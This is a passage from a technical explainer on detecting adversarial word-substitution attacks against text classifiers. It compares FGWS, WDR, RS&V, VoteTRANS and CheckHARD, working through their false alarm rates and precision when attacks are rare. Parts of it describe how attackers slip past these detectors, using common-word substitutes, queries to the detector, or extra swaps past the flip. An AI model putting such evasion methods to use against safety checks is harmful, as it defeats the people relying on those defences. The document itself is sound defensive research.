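| missed | flagged | 0.35 × 0.10 = 3.5% | never |
| flagged | flagged | 0.65 × 0.10 = 6.5% | in a share a of pairs |
| missed | not flagged | 0.35 × 0.90 = 31.5% | in a share b of pairs |

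So 71.6 = 58.5 + 6.5a + 31.5b. Since a is between 0 and 1, b is between 0.21 and 0.42. A missed attack therefore scores higher than an unflagged, unaltered text in at most 42% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Below the threshold, the score doesn't help find attacks, and if anything, attacks tend to score lower than unaltered texts.

The same calculation applies to all 30 combinations in Yoo and colleagues' results. For BAE and TF-adj, the AUC of FGWS is 2 to 8 points below the straight-line value in all 14 cases. For TextFooler, it is within about 2 points of that value, usually below it. For PWWS, it is above that value in 7 of 8 cases.

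Yoo and colleagues define the AUC only as the area under the curve. They don't say how they scored texts in which FGWS replaced no words, but under the algorithm the score change for these texts is exactly zero, as in the *Graduation Day* review. What follows is inferred from how the algorithm works.

If the missed attacks and the unflagged texts all had a score change of zero, every pair would be a tie, and b would be 0.5. For b to be lower, many missed attacks must have lower score changes than the unaltered texts. The starting prediction scores could explain this. A confident prediction on an unaltered text may have a score of 0.99, which can hardly rise, so a harmless replacement tends to lower it slightly, and this counts as a small positive score change. The score of an attacked text near the decision boundary has plenty of room to rise. If FGWS replaces other words instead of the attacker's,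 the wrong class's score may rise, as it did in the anime review, where the score change was −0.134. Missed attacks would then have score changes at or below zero, while many unaltered texts would have changes just above it.

Another experiment by Yoo and colleagues is consistent with this. They had TextFooler and PWWS continue their attacks on IMDb until the wrong class scored above 0.9, which left less room for that score to rise. The AUC of FGWS went up by 0.8 to 2.5 points. But the longer attacks also changed more words, giving FGWS more to undo, which could explain the increase just as well.

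Lowering γ further is not worthwhile for a defender facing BAE, because past the 10% mark FGWS would on average find the remaining attacks no faster than flagging the remaining texts at random.

The AUC and the true positive rate can rank detectors differently. Yoo and colleagues tested a baseline that flags texts to which GPT-2, a 2019 language model, assigns low probability. Against BAE on AG News with BERT, the baseline caught 31.2% of the adversarial examples at a 10% false positive rate and FGWS caught 64.3%, but the baseline had the higher AUC, 73.0 against 71.3. FGWS is the better choice here for anyone who can tolerate a false positive rate of at most 10%, because the AUC also counts performance at higher rates.

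### Substitutes of equal frequency

BAE uses common words because they fit the sentence, not to evade FGWS. An attacker trying to evade FGWS could require substitutes to be as frequent as the words they replace. Mozes and colleagues found in a preliminary test that this restriction made the attacks much weaker, but they did not determine whether FGWS would catch the attacks that still succeed.

An attack that FGWS can't detect is little threat if it rarely succeeds, so the useful figure is the share of texts on which the attack changes the label and FGWS misses it. Calculating this share requires the attack's success rate and the rate at which FGWS misses the successes. Mozes and colleagues give neither rate for their restricted attacks, but both are available for the attacks in Yoo and colleagues' benchmark. On IMDb, for example, BAE succeeded on 64% of the reviews that BERT had labelled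 correctly, and FGWS missed 37.9% of those successes, so the attack succeeded undetected on 24% of the correctly labelled reviews. The table gives this share for each attack on BERT, with FGWS set to a 10% false positive rate.

| Dataset | PWWS | TextFooler | BAE | TF-adj |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 11% | 15% | 24% | 3% |
| AG News | 5% | 14% | 5% | 2% |
| SST-2 | 17% | 38% | 40% | – |

On IMDb, BAE is the most dangerous of the four attacks by this measure, but on AG News it changes the label and escapes detection only about a third as often as TextFooler. FGWS misses a larger share of BAE's examples on AG News, but BAE changed the label of only 14% of the texts, compared with 81% for TextFooler. TF-adj succeeds in both least often on the two datasets with results, even though FGWS is fairly bad at detecting it.

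This gives some support to the idea that restricting an attacker to inconspicuous words makes its attacks less successful, but it doesn't settle the question, because neither BAE nor TF-adj requires substitutes to be as common as the words they replace. BAE on IMDb also shows that an attacker can gain more from the restriction than it loses. A language model can propose common words that a thesaurus would not list, so an equal-frequency attack built on one might have more candidates left than the attacks Mozes and colleagues restricted.

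An equal-frequency attack could also leave traces that FGWS doesn't measure. In the "stunning" example from Lu and colleagues, the substitute was more common than the original word but never occurred next to its new neighbours in the training data. A detector that counted word pairs might detect such a swap. It would probably work less well against BAE, which uses BERT to generate substitutes that fit the surrounding words.

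### Attacks and classifiers built on large language models

All the FGWS scores above come from attacks from 2018 to 2020 on classifiers no newer than BERT and similar models, so they are weak evidence about texts altered by today's large language models. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) reports that a simple detector based on GPT-4o missed 92 to 100% of the adversarial texts that the paper's language-model attacks produced.

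FGWS would probably also do poorly on sentences rephrased by a large language model. The model can use everyday words, which leaves few rare words for FGWS to replace. If the model also changes the word order or sentence structure, replacing individual words can't restore the original.

FGWS is harder to apply when the classifier is a large language model, because it needs word counts from the classifier's training data. When someone instructs a general-purpose model to label reviews, there are no labelled training reviews to count, and the model's own training data is usually not public. The defender would have to take the counts from other text. A very large corpus contains almost every English word, so δ would have to be retuned, and a word's frequency might be only weakly related to how well the model handles it.

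## False alarms on unaltered text

FGWS replaces each word below the frequency threshold δ with the most common candidate it can find. Unaltered text can also contain such rare words, including names, technical terms and slightly unusual adverbs. Replacing them usually hardly changes the classifier's score, but if the score falls far enough, FGWS flags the unaltered text as an attack.

### Two honest reviews that FGWS flagged

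Mozes and colleagues print one false alarm from each dataset. In the IMDb example, the "podgey" review, a fan praises a rock trio and writes "i wholeheartedly recommend this dvd". FGWS replaced nine words. Some replacements are sensible, such as "explanation" for "clarification" and "transport" for "logistics". "Munich" became "germany", which is only less precise. But "wholeheartedly" became "disagree", which changed the recommendation to "i disagree recommend this dvd".

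RoBERTa had given the review a positive score of 99.4%. After the replacements, it predicted negative with 50.1%, leaving 49.9% for positive, so the score change was 0.994 − 0.499 = 0.495. Mozes and colleagues don't measure the effect of each replacement separately, but "disagree" is the obvious explanation. The reviewer also says they were "very disappointed" about a cancelled concert, and that complaint probably affected the score more once the recommendation no longer made sense.

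The SST-2 text describes a film as a "tony hawk skating video" mixed with war footage and set to "jersey shore techno". FGWS changed "tony hawk" to "kevin pitch" and apparently changed "jersey shore techno" to "new sea music". The negative score fell from 83.6% to 34.3%, a score change of 0.493. The original sentence contains no openly negative word. Its mockery depends on what readers associate with skateboarding videos and the Jersey Shore, and little of it remains without the names. RoBERTa may have learned some of those associations.

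These score changes are as large as those from real attacks. The IMDb review in which PWWS changed "good" to "undecomposed" had a score change of 0.490, slightly less than that of the unaltered "podgey" review with the same classifier. Any decision threshold γ low enough to flag the attack would also flag the unaltered review.

Bad replacements cause a false alarm only if they substantially lower the classifier's score for its original prediction. In the "cheesey" review, FGWS changed "plotless" to "unwatchable", which means something else, but the negative score stayed at 99.9%, presumably because "unwatchable" is also an insult and the reviewer had already called the film "awful".

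Many rare words matter little to a sentence's meaning. Zhu and colleagues note that the words that look least natural in unaltered sentences are typically names, rare entities and connecting words, which are seldom central to the meaning. Their detector selects words by context instead of frequency, but FGWS would often select the names and rare entities too. The Tony Hawk sentence is an exception because its joke depends on the names.

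### Why a word's neighbours include its opposites

FGWS takes some of its candidates from GloVe embeddings. Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016), in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, point out that such embeddings do not distinguish words with similar meanings from words that are merely associated. For example, "disagree" and "wholeheartedly" are neither synonyms nor opposites, but they are associated because people often write "wholeheartedly agree" and "wholeheartedly disagree". "Tony" and "Kevin" are associated because both are first names and appear in the same places in a sentence.

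"Pitch" for "hawk" probably came from WordNet instead, which lists both as verbs for selling goods. FGWS doesn't check which sense the sentence uses.

Opposites are a particularly harmful case of the same problem. "The hotel was expensive" and "the hotel was inexpensive" are equally natural sentences, and the words around the adjective are identical. A method that learns only from surrounding words has little to separate the two. Mrkšić and colleagues list the five nearest GloVe neighbours of some words:

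| Word | Nearest neighbours in GloVe |
|---|---|
| expensive | pricey, cheaper, costly, overpriced, inexpensive |
| east | west, north, south, southeast, northeast |
| British | American, Australian, Britain, European, England |

Replacing a word with one of its nearest neighbours in a word embedding can reverse the sentiment of a text. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Refining Word Embeddings for Sentiment Analysis*, took words that people had rated from 1 (most negative) to 9 (most positive) and looked up the ten nearest neighbours of each. In GloVe, an average of 24.0% of the neighbours had the opposite polarity. The neighbours of "good" included "bad" and "lousy".

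That figure doesn't directly measure the rate of harmful replacements. Yu and colleagues drew the neighbours only from their list of 13,915 rated words, whereas FGWS can also use WordNet synonyms. They also treat 5 as the dividing line, so two nearly neutral words rated 4.9 and 5.1 would presumably count as opposites.

The rule for choosing among candidates can make false alarms more likely because it favors frequent words over closer synonyms. If "lousy" is a suspect word and "good" is one of its candidates, FGWS would choose "good" over almost any closer synonym, because "good" has a log frequency φ of 9.22 on IMDb, or about 10,100 occurrences. The replacement would reverse the word's meaning.

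Mrkšić and colleagues offer a partial remedy, called counter-fitting. It starts from finished embeddings and adjusts them to reduce three penalties:

- for each listed pair of opposites whose vectors are closer than a right angle,
- for each listed pair of synonyms, in proportion to the distance between them,
- for each pair of former neighbours that the adjustment moves apart.

The distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors. Counter-fitting removes "cheaper" and "inexpensive" from the nearest neighbours of "expensive", which are then "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford". It raised the correlation of GloVe's similarities with human judgements from 0.41 to 0.58 and took less than two minutes on a laptop.

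TextFooler and the genetic attack already use counter-fitted embeddings. FGWS could use them too, and might then more often find the words those attacks replaced. But counter-fitting would not remove every bad candidate. The neighbours of "British" still include "London" and "BBC" afterwards, and a first name has no synonyms for counter-fitting to pull it towards.

### What the replacements do to accuracy

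Mozes and colleagues measured the overall harm by running FGWS on the unaltered test texts and classifying the results. The table gives the change in the classifiers' accuracy in percentage points.

| Dataset | CNN | LSTM | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 0.0 | +1.0 | −0.2 |
| SST-2 | −1.8 | −2.9 | −1.8 |

The losses are small, and the LSTM improved on IMDb. The losses are larger on SST-2, probably because FGWS changes a larger share of the important words in its short texts.

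The change in accuracy is a poor measure of false alarms. For RoBERTa on the 2,000 IMDb reviews, accuracy fell by 0.2 points, a net loss of four correct labels. FGWS flagged 9.3% of unaltered IMDb texts, which would be about 186 of those reviews. On SST-2, the net loss was about 33 correct labels, while the false positive rate of 11.4% corresponds to about 208 texts.

The figures are compatible for two reasons. First, the score can fall by more than γ without changing the predicted class. Second, the accuracy figures are net changes, so a replacement that makes a correct label wrong offsets one that corrects a wrong label. FGWS may also flag a text whose label was corrected. That counts as a false alarm because nobody attacked the text, even though the classifier had made a mistake and a human check would have been useful.

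### False positive rates and the price of lowering them

The false alarm rate of 11.4% on the SST-2 test texts is above the 10% that Mozes and colleagues allowed on the validation texts when they set γ. With 872 validation texts and 1,821 test texts, the difference of 1.4 points is about 1.1 standard errors, which is ordinary sampling noise.

The rate varies much more when nobody adjusts γ to the classifier. *RedHerring Attack* (Rusert, 2025) used the same FGWS setting throughout, with γ at 0.05, and reports how often FGWS correctly passed unaltered texts. Subtracting those figures from 100% gives these false positive rates, in percent. ALBERT is a compact relative of BERT, and T5 is a language model that writes the label as text.

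| Classifier | AG News | IMDb | Rotten Tomatoes | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT | 18.1 | 11.0 | 23.6 | 16.3 |
| RoBERTa | 20.0 | 7.9 | 9.2 | 8.9 |
| DistilBERT | 11.9 | 13.5 | – | 51.3 |
| BERT | – | – | 15.5 | – |
| T5 | – | – | 14.7 | 12.6 |

The 51.3% false-alarm rate comes from a classifier that labelled only 55.7% of SST-2 texts correctly, barely better than guessing. It is probably unsure of most texts, so even small changes would move its scores. Without this classifier, the rates range from 7.9% to 23.6%.

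On Rotten Tomatoes, FGWS raised false alarms more than twice as often with ALBERT as with RoBERTa. FGWS chooses suspect words and their replacements using word counts, not the classifier, so both classifiers presumably received the same rewritten sentences, and ALBERT's scores changed more. A value of γ that works for one classifier can therefore be far too low for another, even on the same texts.

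Mozes and colleagues repeated their RoBERTa experiments with the false positive rate limited to 1% and 5%, retuning δ for each limit. Depending on the attack and the limit, the detection rate ranged from 33.6% to 90.0% on IMDb and from 31.7% to 67.2% on SST-2. A stricter limit lowers detection, so the lowest rate on each dataset is from the 1% limit and the highest is from the 5% limit.

At the usual 10% limit, the IMDb range was 76.4% to 92.0%. Lowering the limit to 5% barely reduced detection of the easiest attack, but at 1% FGWS missed about two thirds of the hardest one. Mozes and colleagues conclude that FGWS could still catch a useful share of attacks "without creating an excessive burden of false positives", though whether the burden is excessive depends on how many attacks there are.

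*The Best Defense is Attack* (2023) reports a false positive rate of only about 2% on natural texts, with a detector trained jointly with the classifier. Comparing this rate with that of FGWS isn't quite fair to FGWS, which can be added to a finished classifier without retraining.

### What a flag is worth when attacks are rare

Mozes and colleagues test FGWS on equal numbers of adversarial and unaltered texts. This makes scores comparable between attacks, but attacks are unlikely to make up half of the reviews on a review site.

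Take the results for PWWS on IMDb, where FGWS caught 76.4% of the adversarial examples and flagged 9.3% of the unaltered texts. Suppose a site receives 10,000 reviews and 1 in 100 is adversarial:

1. There are 100 adversarial reviews, and FGWS flags about 76 of them.
2. There are 9,900 honest reviews, and FGWS flags 9.3% of them, or about 921.
3. FGWS flags about 997 reviews in total, of which 76 are adversarial. That is 7.7%.

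So more than nine out of ten flags are wrong. If 1 review in 10 is adversarial, FGWS flags 764 of the 1,000 adversarial reviews and 837 of the 9,000 honest ones, and 47.7% of the flags are right. In general, if a share p of all texts is adversarial, the precision is

p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

The table applies this formula to FGWS as above and to a hypothetical detector that catches every attack but also flags 10% of unaltered texts. The last column uses the stricter FGWS setting, with the lowest detection rate on IMDb and a false positive rate of exactly 1%.

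| Share of texts that are adversarial | FGWS, 76.4% caught, 9.3% false positives | Perfect detection, 10% false positives | FGWS, 33.6% caught, 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 89.1% | 90.9% | 97.1% |
| 1 in 10 | 47.7% | 52.6% | 78.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 7.7% | 9.2% | 25.3% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.8% | 1.0% | 3.3% |

When attacks are rare, even catching all of them hardly raises the share of flags that are correct, because almost all flags fall on unaltered texts. That share depends mainly on the false positive rate. The strict setting misses two thirds of the attacks, but when 1 text in 100 is adversarial, its flags are more than three times as likely to be correct as those from the looser setting. A site whose moderators check every flag may well prefer the strict setting. Zhu and colleagues still reported detection at a 10% false positive rate in 2026. At that rate, with 1 text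 in 100 adversarial, even a detector that catches every attack has only 9.2% precision.

F1 also drops sharply as adversarial texts become rarer. The F1 of 82.3% for PWWS on IMDb comes from a balanced test, in which half the texts are adversarial. At the same threshold, F1 would be 58.7% if 1 in 10 texts were adversarial and 13.9% if 1 in 100 were.

Papers also define "false positive rate" differently. *Repairing Adversarial Texts through Perturbation* (2022) uses it for the share of flagged texts that are normal, and reports averages of 21% and 26% for two classifiers. By that definition, FGWS would have a rate of 10.9% in the balanced PWWS test, and 92.3% if 1 text in 100 were adversarial. None of these rates is comparable with the 9.3% above.

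False alarms can happen by accident, but Rusert found that people can also cause them on purpose. FGWS was the most affected of the three detectors tested.

### Text unlike the training data

FGWS is likely to raise more false alarms when a classifier trained on film reviews has to label reviews of kitchen appliances. Its word counts come from the film reviews, so it would treat ordinary kitchen words as rare and replace them with whichever candidates film reviewers use most. The threshold γ was tuned on film reviews, where FGWS makes fewer replacements, so it would probably be too low for the kitchen reviews.

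The same thing can happen gradually without a change of subject, as new actors, products and slang appear after the training data was collected.

The FGWS experiments described so far don't test this risk, because the detector always works on the kind of text that the classifier was trained on. Studies of other detectors suggest that the risk is real. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) tests detectors for prompt injection, text that tries to make a language model follow an attacker's instructions. The benchmark includes 250 harmless and 250 malicious texts from each of four specialised fields. On legal texts, a detector built on DistilBERT still caught nearly every attack, but its false positive rate rose. On computer code, it caught only 43.5% of attacks, while its false positive rate stayed low.

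Detectors of machine-written text also raise false alarms. In *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026), a detector with a high AUC labelled most human-written text from unfamiliar fields as machine-written at a usable threshold. The AUC did not reflect these errors because it measures only how well a detector ranks texts. If every score in a new field rises by the same amount, the ranking within that field stays the same, but many more human-written texts score above the old threshold.

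Text length can have this effect too. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) set the thresholds of nine such detectors to flag 1% of human texts, and one of them then flagged 61% of human texts that were 50 words long. FGWS may have the same problem, because a γ tuned on long IMDb reviews could be too low for one-sentence comments.

These detectors work differently from FGWS, so their error rates don't apply to it. Like them, FGWS uses a threshold fitted to one kind of text. It also has its own weakness, because it treats a word that is new to the classifier as a possible sign of attack. *Understanding, Detecting, and Separating Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Samples in Text Classification* (2022) is about distinguishing unfamiliar texts from attacked ones.

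The owner of a classifier can estimate the false alarm rate in a new field from a few hundred unaltered texts and raise γ if necessary. Measuring how many attacks FGWS then misses is more work, because it also requires attacked texts from that field.

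## Detectors that test every word or many random replacements

FGWS uses word counts to choose in advance which words to replace. This is unreliable because it misses common substitutes and selects rare words that the attacker didn't change. Detectors published between 2021 and 2023 instead test every word in the text or replace many words at random. They find more attacks than FGWS, especially those generated by BAE, but they query the victim classifier many more times. As of 2026, they are used mainly as baselines for newer detectors.

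### Masking each word in turn

Mosca and colleagues call their measure Word-level Differential Reaction (WDR). It uses logits, which are the raw outputs a classifier computes for each class before it converts them into probabilities. The detector first finds the predicted class y. It then replaces one word x with an unknown-word token, submits the text again and computes

WDR(x) = logit of y − highest logit of any other class

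with both logits taken from the text without x. A positive value means that the classifier still predicts y. A negative value means that masking this one word changes the prediction. With two classes, WDR is the quantity z from the score formula given earlier, so it converts directly into a prediction score.

The damning film review from the first section, in which an attack changed "worst" to "tough" and "sick" to "silly", shows the idea.

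| Text | Masked word | WDR | Score of the predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (negative) | none | 6.89 | 99.9% |
| Original (negative) | worst | 3.43 | 96.9% |
| Original (negative) | sick | 6.76 | 99.9% |
| Attacked (positive) | none | 4.02 | 98.2% |
| Attacked (positive) | tough | −3.64 | 2.6% |
| Attacked (positive) | silly | −2.75 | 6.0% |
| Attacked (positive) | absolutely | 0.79 | 68.8% |

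"Worst" is the most influential of the original words listed, but the classifier stays confident without it because "trash" and "sick joke" remain. In the attacked review, masking either "tough" or "silly" brings back the correct label, even though the other substitute is still there. Masking "tough" removes it without restoring "worst", so the classifier gets the correct label from the rest of the review.

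The attacked review's score is also sensitive to words that the attack did not change. Masking "absolutely" lowers the WDR from 4.02 to 0.79 in the attacked review, but only from 6.89 to 6.86 in the original. The prediction for the attacked review seems to depend on the exact wording of the whole text, so the detector can use evidence from other words as well as the two substitutes.

Despite its name, WDR doesn't subtract the output after masking from the output before, so a text the classifier was barely sure about will have low WDR values for all its words, whether or not anyone attacked it.

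### From WDR values to a decision

A text yields one value per word, and a single threshold would leave most of them unused. Mosca and colleagues sort the values, pad the list with zeros to a fixed length and pass it to a second classifier made of gradient-boosted trees. These are small decision trees built in sequence, where each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. They used 29 trees, trained on 1,500 adversarial examples and 1,500 unaltered texts.

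The choice of model made little difference, with six kinds of classifier scoring between 90.4% and 92.4% F1 on the same task. Mosca and colleagues used SHAP, a method that estimates how much each input contributes to a model's output, and found that the first three values in the sorted list mattered most. They suggest this is because most attacks need only two or three swaps.

The trees output a probability, and the detector normally flags a text above 0.5. Lowering this threshold to 0.15 raised the true positive rate from 95.2% to 98.4%, but it also raised the false positive rate from 10.5% to 17.7%. Mosca and colleagues consider this a small drawback and recommend a lower threshold particularly where attacks are infrequent and false alarms do little harm. But if 1 text in 100 is adversarial, the share of flags that are correct falls from about 8% to 5%, so rare attacks are a reason against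 lowering the threshold unless checking a flag takes almost no effort.

### What training on one attack buys and risks

Mosca and colleagues trained the detector on PWWS attacks against DistilBERT on IMDb, then ran it unchanged on other attacks, classifiers and datasets. The false positive rates below are estimated from the other two columns, on the assumption that F1 is an average over the adversarial and unaltered classes. This assumption reproduces the paper's results for different thresholds. All figures are percentages.

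| Victim and dataset | Attack | F1 | True positive rate | False positive rate (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, IMDb | PWWS | 92.1 | 94.2 | 10 |
| DistilBERT, IMDb | TextFooler | 94.2 | 97.3 | 9 |
| DistilBERT, IMDb | BAE | 88.0 | 96.3 | 20 |
| CNN, IMDb | PWWS | 84.3 | 90.0 | 21 |
| DistilBERT, AG News | PWWS | 93.1 | 96.1 | 10 |
| DistilBERT, AG News | BAE | 81.0 | 95.4 | 33 |
| DistilBERT, Rotten Tomatoes | PWWS | 74.1 | 85.1 | 36 |
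| DistilBERT, Rotten Tomatoes | BAE | 68.5 | 82.2 | 44 |
| BERT, Yelp | PWWS | 89.4 | 85.3 | 6 |

The trained detector can recognise attacks it was not trained on. It was trained on PWWS but did better on TextFooler, and it caught 96.3% of BAE's examples on IMDb, where FGWS caught about half. It also worked on the four classes of AG News without retraining, even though it was trained on two, because WDR compares the predicted class's score only with the highest score among the other classes.

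These detectors risk raising false alarms. On Rotten Tomatoes, WDR caught far more of BAE's examples than FGWS did, but by this estimate it also flagged 44% of the unaltered sentences. If the F1 score refers to adversarial texts alone, the rate would be 58%. This is probably because a single ordinary word can decide the prediction in a short text, as explained earlier.

The false positive rate is 10% in one AG News row and 33% in the other, even though both use unaltered AG News texts. This is probably because the test pairs each adversarial example with its own original. BAE seldom succeeds on AG News, and the texts it does flip are probably ones the classifier already scored with low confidence, so their originals are unstable too.

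On Yelp, FGWS had a higher F1 than WDR against PWWS attacks (91.2% versus 89.4%). WDR's F1 fell to 86.2% when it was trained on AG News instead.

The detector's results also depend on which texts it is trained on. Mosca and colleagues trained it on 30 different random samples, and for BAE attacks on Rotten Tomatoes, the 95% confidence interval for the true positive rate was ±9 percentage points.

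A later experiment suggests that matching the classifier matters more than matching the attack. *VoteTRANS* (Nguyen-Son, Hidano and colleagues, 2023) trained WDR on TextFooler attacks against a CNN on AG News and reported an F1 of 95.4% on PWWS attacks against the same CNN. Mosca and colleagues had trained it on PWWS attacks against DistilBERT and reached 91.1% on that CNN. This makes sense because the trees learn fixed cut-offs, and different classifiers can produce logits on different scales. A defender can avoid this weakness by training on their own classifier. The attack still makes some difference, though, since training on BAE gave only 88.7%.

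### Random replacements and a vote

Wang, Xiong and He (2021), in *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples through Randomized Substitution and Vote*, need no sample attacks for training. Their method, RS&V, works as follows:

1. Set aside the most common words in the training data, such as "the", which the method never replaces.
2. Make 25 copies of the text. In each copy, pick words at random, up to 60% of the text for AG News and 80% for IMDb, and replace each with a random synonym.
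3. Submit the 25 copies and add up their logits for each class.
4. Flag the text if the class with the highest total differs from the prediction for the text as received.

The synonyms come from WordNet and counter-fitted GloVe embeddings, and many are bad. In one AG News text, TextFooler had moved a CNN's prediction from science and technology (99.0%) to world news (54.2%). One copy replaced "puts" with "blue", so that a security flaw "blue users" at risk, but the vote still favoured science and technology with 93.6%. Combining the copies helps because a bad synonym appears in only some of them. Accuracy levelled off at about ten copies.

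Wang and colleagues say the method works because an attacker's words influence one another, and random replacements break up this coordinated set. They support this with an experiment in which they randomly masked 40% of the words in AG News texts. The CNN still labelled over 90% of the unattacked texts correctly, and it returned to the correct label on half of the texts that TextFooler had attacked.

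This shows that attacked texts are fragile, but not that the substitutes depend on one another. A text just past the decision boundary would also return to the correct side if each substitute affected the score independently. Many attacked texts contain only one substitute, so there is no other for it to depend on. In *CHECKHARD*, Nguyen-Son, Ung and colleagues (2022) counted the words that PWWS changed to fool a CNN. It changed only one word in 49.7% of the adversarial examples on SST-2 and in 35.9% of those on IMDb.

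The results are good whatever the explanation. Wang and colleagues tested five attacks on three classifiers, using AG News, IMDb and Yahoo! Answers, a set of short questions and answers with ten topics. These are the F1 scores averaged over the attacks, in percent:

| Dataset | CNN | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 93.2 | 92.1 | 91.6 |
| IMDb | 94.5 | 96.5 | 96.3 |
| Yahoo! Answers | 92.8 | 93.0 | 89.8 |

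RS&V had a higher F1 than FGWS in all 45 comparisons. However, all five attacks in the test substitute synonyms, and they don't include BAE, the attack that FGWS detects least well.

RS&V also has no decision threshold. It flags a text exactly when the vote changes the label, so a defender can't directly set a false positive rate of 1%. Because every false alarm changes a label, accuracy on unaltered text is a better guide to the false positive rate here than it was for FGWS. That accuracy fell by at most 0.9 points, although the vote will have hidden some false alarms by also correcting some of the classifier's own mistakes.

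### Attackers who know about the detector

Mozes and colleagues left open how well FGWS would work against an attacker who tries to evade it. Wang and colleagues tested this on AG News with a CNN, letting each attack query the classifier and the detector together. With FGWS, the CNN's accuracy was 42.7% to 50.9%, compared with 75.8% to 80.0% when the attacks ignored the detector. FGWS therefore lost most of its benefit. Wang and colleagues think the attacks switched to common words.

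With RS&V, accuracy stayed between 81.4% and 89.4%. Part of this robustness may come from how the attacks work. They decide which swaps to keep by comparing successive outputs, and RS&V's output varies slightly each time, which can mislead them. An attacker could submit the same text several times and average the outputs, but Wang and colleagues don't test that.

### A separate vote on every word

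VoteTRANS combines parts of both approaches. Like WDR, it alters one word at a time, and like RS&V, it tries several replacements and takes a vote. It borrows an existing attack program to supply the replacements:

1. Record the class that the victim classifier predicts for the text.
2. Take the words in order of importance. For each one, get a list of replacements from the borrowed attack, for example WordNet synonyms from PWWS.
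3. Submit one version of the text for each replacement and record the predicted classes.
4. If most versions get a different class from the original text, or the vote is tied, flag the text and stop. If no word produces such a result, pass the text.

In one AG News text, the PWWS attack changed "test wireless public transport" to "tryout radiocommunication public transport", which changed a CNN's prediction from science and technology to business. When VoteTRANS replaces "radiocommunication" with "radio" or "wireless", the CNN predicts science and technology again, and VoteTRANS flags the text. VoteTRANS needs only the predicted classes, so it also works with a service that doesn't return scores.

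Most of the published results use a support model, a second classifier for the same task that votes alongside the victim. Nguyen-Son and colleagues used RoBERTa for this in most tests. The table compares F1 scores, in percent, for detecting attacks on DistilBERT. WDR was trained on IMDb. "Same attack" means that VoteTRANS took its replacements from the attack being detected.

| Dataset | Attack | WDR | VoteTRANS, same attack | VoteTRANS, PWWS |
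|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | TextFooler | 94.2 | 97.8 | 97.7 |
| IMDb | BAE | 88.0 | 97.7 | 96.3 |
| AG News | BAE | 81.0 | 85.8 | 85.3 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | BAE | 68.5 | 79.1 | 65.5 |

A defender seldom knows which attack to expect, so the results in the last column are the realistic ones. They are nearly as good as those in the column before it on the longer texts, but not on Rotten Tomatoes.

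With one support model, VoteTRANS partly checks whether two classifiers disagree, which can be done without replacing any words. Suppose the attack has fooled the CNN and no replacement changes its prediction, while the support model, RoBERTa, labels every version correctly. Each class then gets half the votes, and VoteTRANS flags the tie. The paper's diagram includes such a case, in which replacing the harmless word "project" produces a tie between business and science.

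Disagreement is a sensible warning sign, but it also occurs when the victim mislabels an unaltered text that RoBERTa gets right. The tests leave out such cases because VoteTRANS follows the set-up of Mosca and colleagues, which excludes unaltered texts that the classifier gets wrong. Nguyen-Son and colleagues had themselves criticised this exclusion in the CheckHARD paper. False alarms would probably be more common in ordinary use than these F1 scores suggest.

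VoteTRANS also works without a support model, so the replacements still matter. Against PWWS attacks on a CNN with AG News, its F1 was 95.2% alone and 96.5% with RoBERTa as the support model.

CheckHARD, an earlier system by some of the same researchers, uses nearly the same procedure but flags a text when the share of changed predictions for any one word exceeds a tuned threshold. Testing words separately can also show which one the attacker altered. On IMDb reviews that PWWS had attacked, CheckHARD's first guess was an altered word in 79.2% of cases, compared with 2.4% for FGWS. CheckHARD was less secure against an attacker who could query it, though it still did better than FGWS. In such a test on SST-2, the CNN's accuracy was 37.0% with CheckHARD and 15.2% with FGWS.

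### Synonyms and misspellings

RS&V still depends on synonyms, so it can't repair a misspelled word. It could catch one by chance when it replaces other words, but Wang and colleagues tested no character-level edits. WDR needs no synonyms because it masks words. Mosca and colleagues didn't design it for misspellings, though they expected the idea to carry over to some extent. Nguyen-Son and colleagues call character-level attacks a challenge for WDR but report no results for WDR on such attacks. In the earlier comparison with Zhang and colleagues' detector, WDR had an F1 of 90.3% on DeepWordBug, a character-level attack.

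VoteTRANS needs the same resources as the attack it borrows. That attack can be DeepWordBug, which edits letters, or Input-Reduction, which deletes words. Against PWWS attacks on a CNN, without a support model, F1 was 94.2% with letter edits, 93.8% with deletions and 91.1% with TextFooler's synonyms. Synonyms were evidently not essential, since editing a word's letters affects a CNN much as masking the word does.

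Nguyen-Son and colleagues tested VoteTRANS on attacks that edit letters. The third attack in the table comes from the paper on the ScRNN spelling corrector and also imitates keyboard slips. The victim is a CNN, and the figures are F1 scores in percent.

| Attack | AG News, alone | AG News, with RoBERTa | IMDb, alone | IMDb, with RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 94.3 | 95.0 | 90.5 | 93.3 |
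| TextBugger | 92.7 | 96.1 | 92.1 | 97.6 |
| Keyboard slips | 66.4 | 80.3 | 77.8 | 82.0 |

In each test, VoteTRANS used the same attack that had produced the adversarial texts, which is the favourable case for it. The low scores in the last row are due largely to false alarms, since VoteTRANS with RoBERTa still caught 98% of those attacks on both datasets.

The CheckHARD paper also tested FGWS on purely character-level attacks, which the comparisons of spelling defences did not measure directly. For a CNN on SST-2, FGWS caught 17.5% of DeepWordBug's examples and flagged 10.2% of unaltered texts, so it did little better than flagging texts at random. CheckHARD caught 75.3% of the examples and flagged 14.9% of unaltered texts. FGWS still raised the CNN's accuracy from 6.0% to 41.4%, more than its detection rate would suggest. Its replacements probably corrected many labels while changing the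 score too little to pass γ.

### When several altered words act together

Testing one word at a time works if undoing one swap is enough, as it usually is when an attack stops as soon as the label flips. It may not be enough when an attack keeps swapping words after the flip.

Suppose the wrong class starts 4 logits behind the right one, each swap gains it 2.5, and masking a substitute cancels that gain completely. After two swaps, the wrong class leads by 1. Masking either substitute puts it 1.5 behind, so WDR is negative. If the attacker makes four swaps, the wrong class leads by 6, and masking any one substitute still leaves it 3.5 ahead. All the WDR values are then positive, like those of an ordinary text that the classifier labels confidently.

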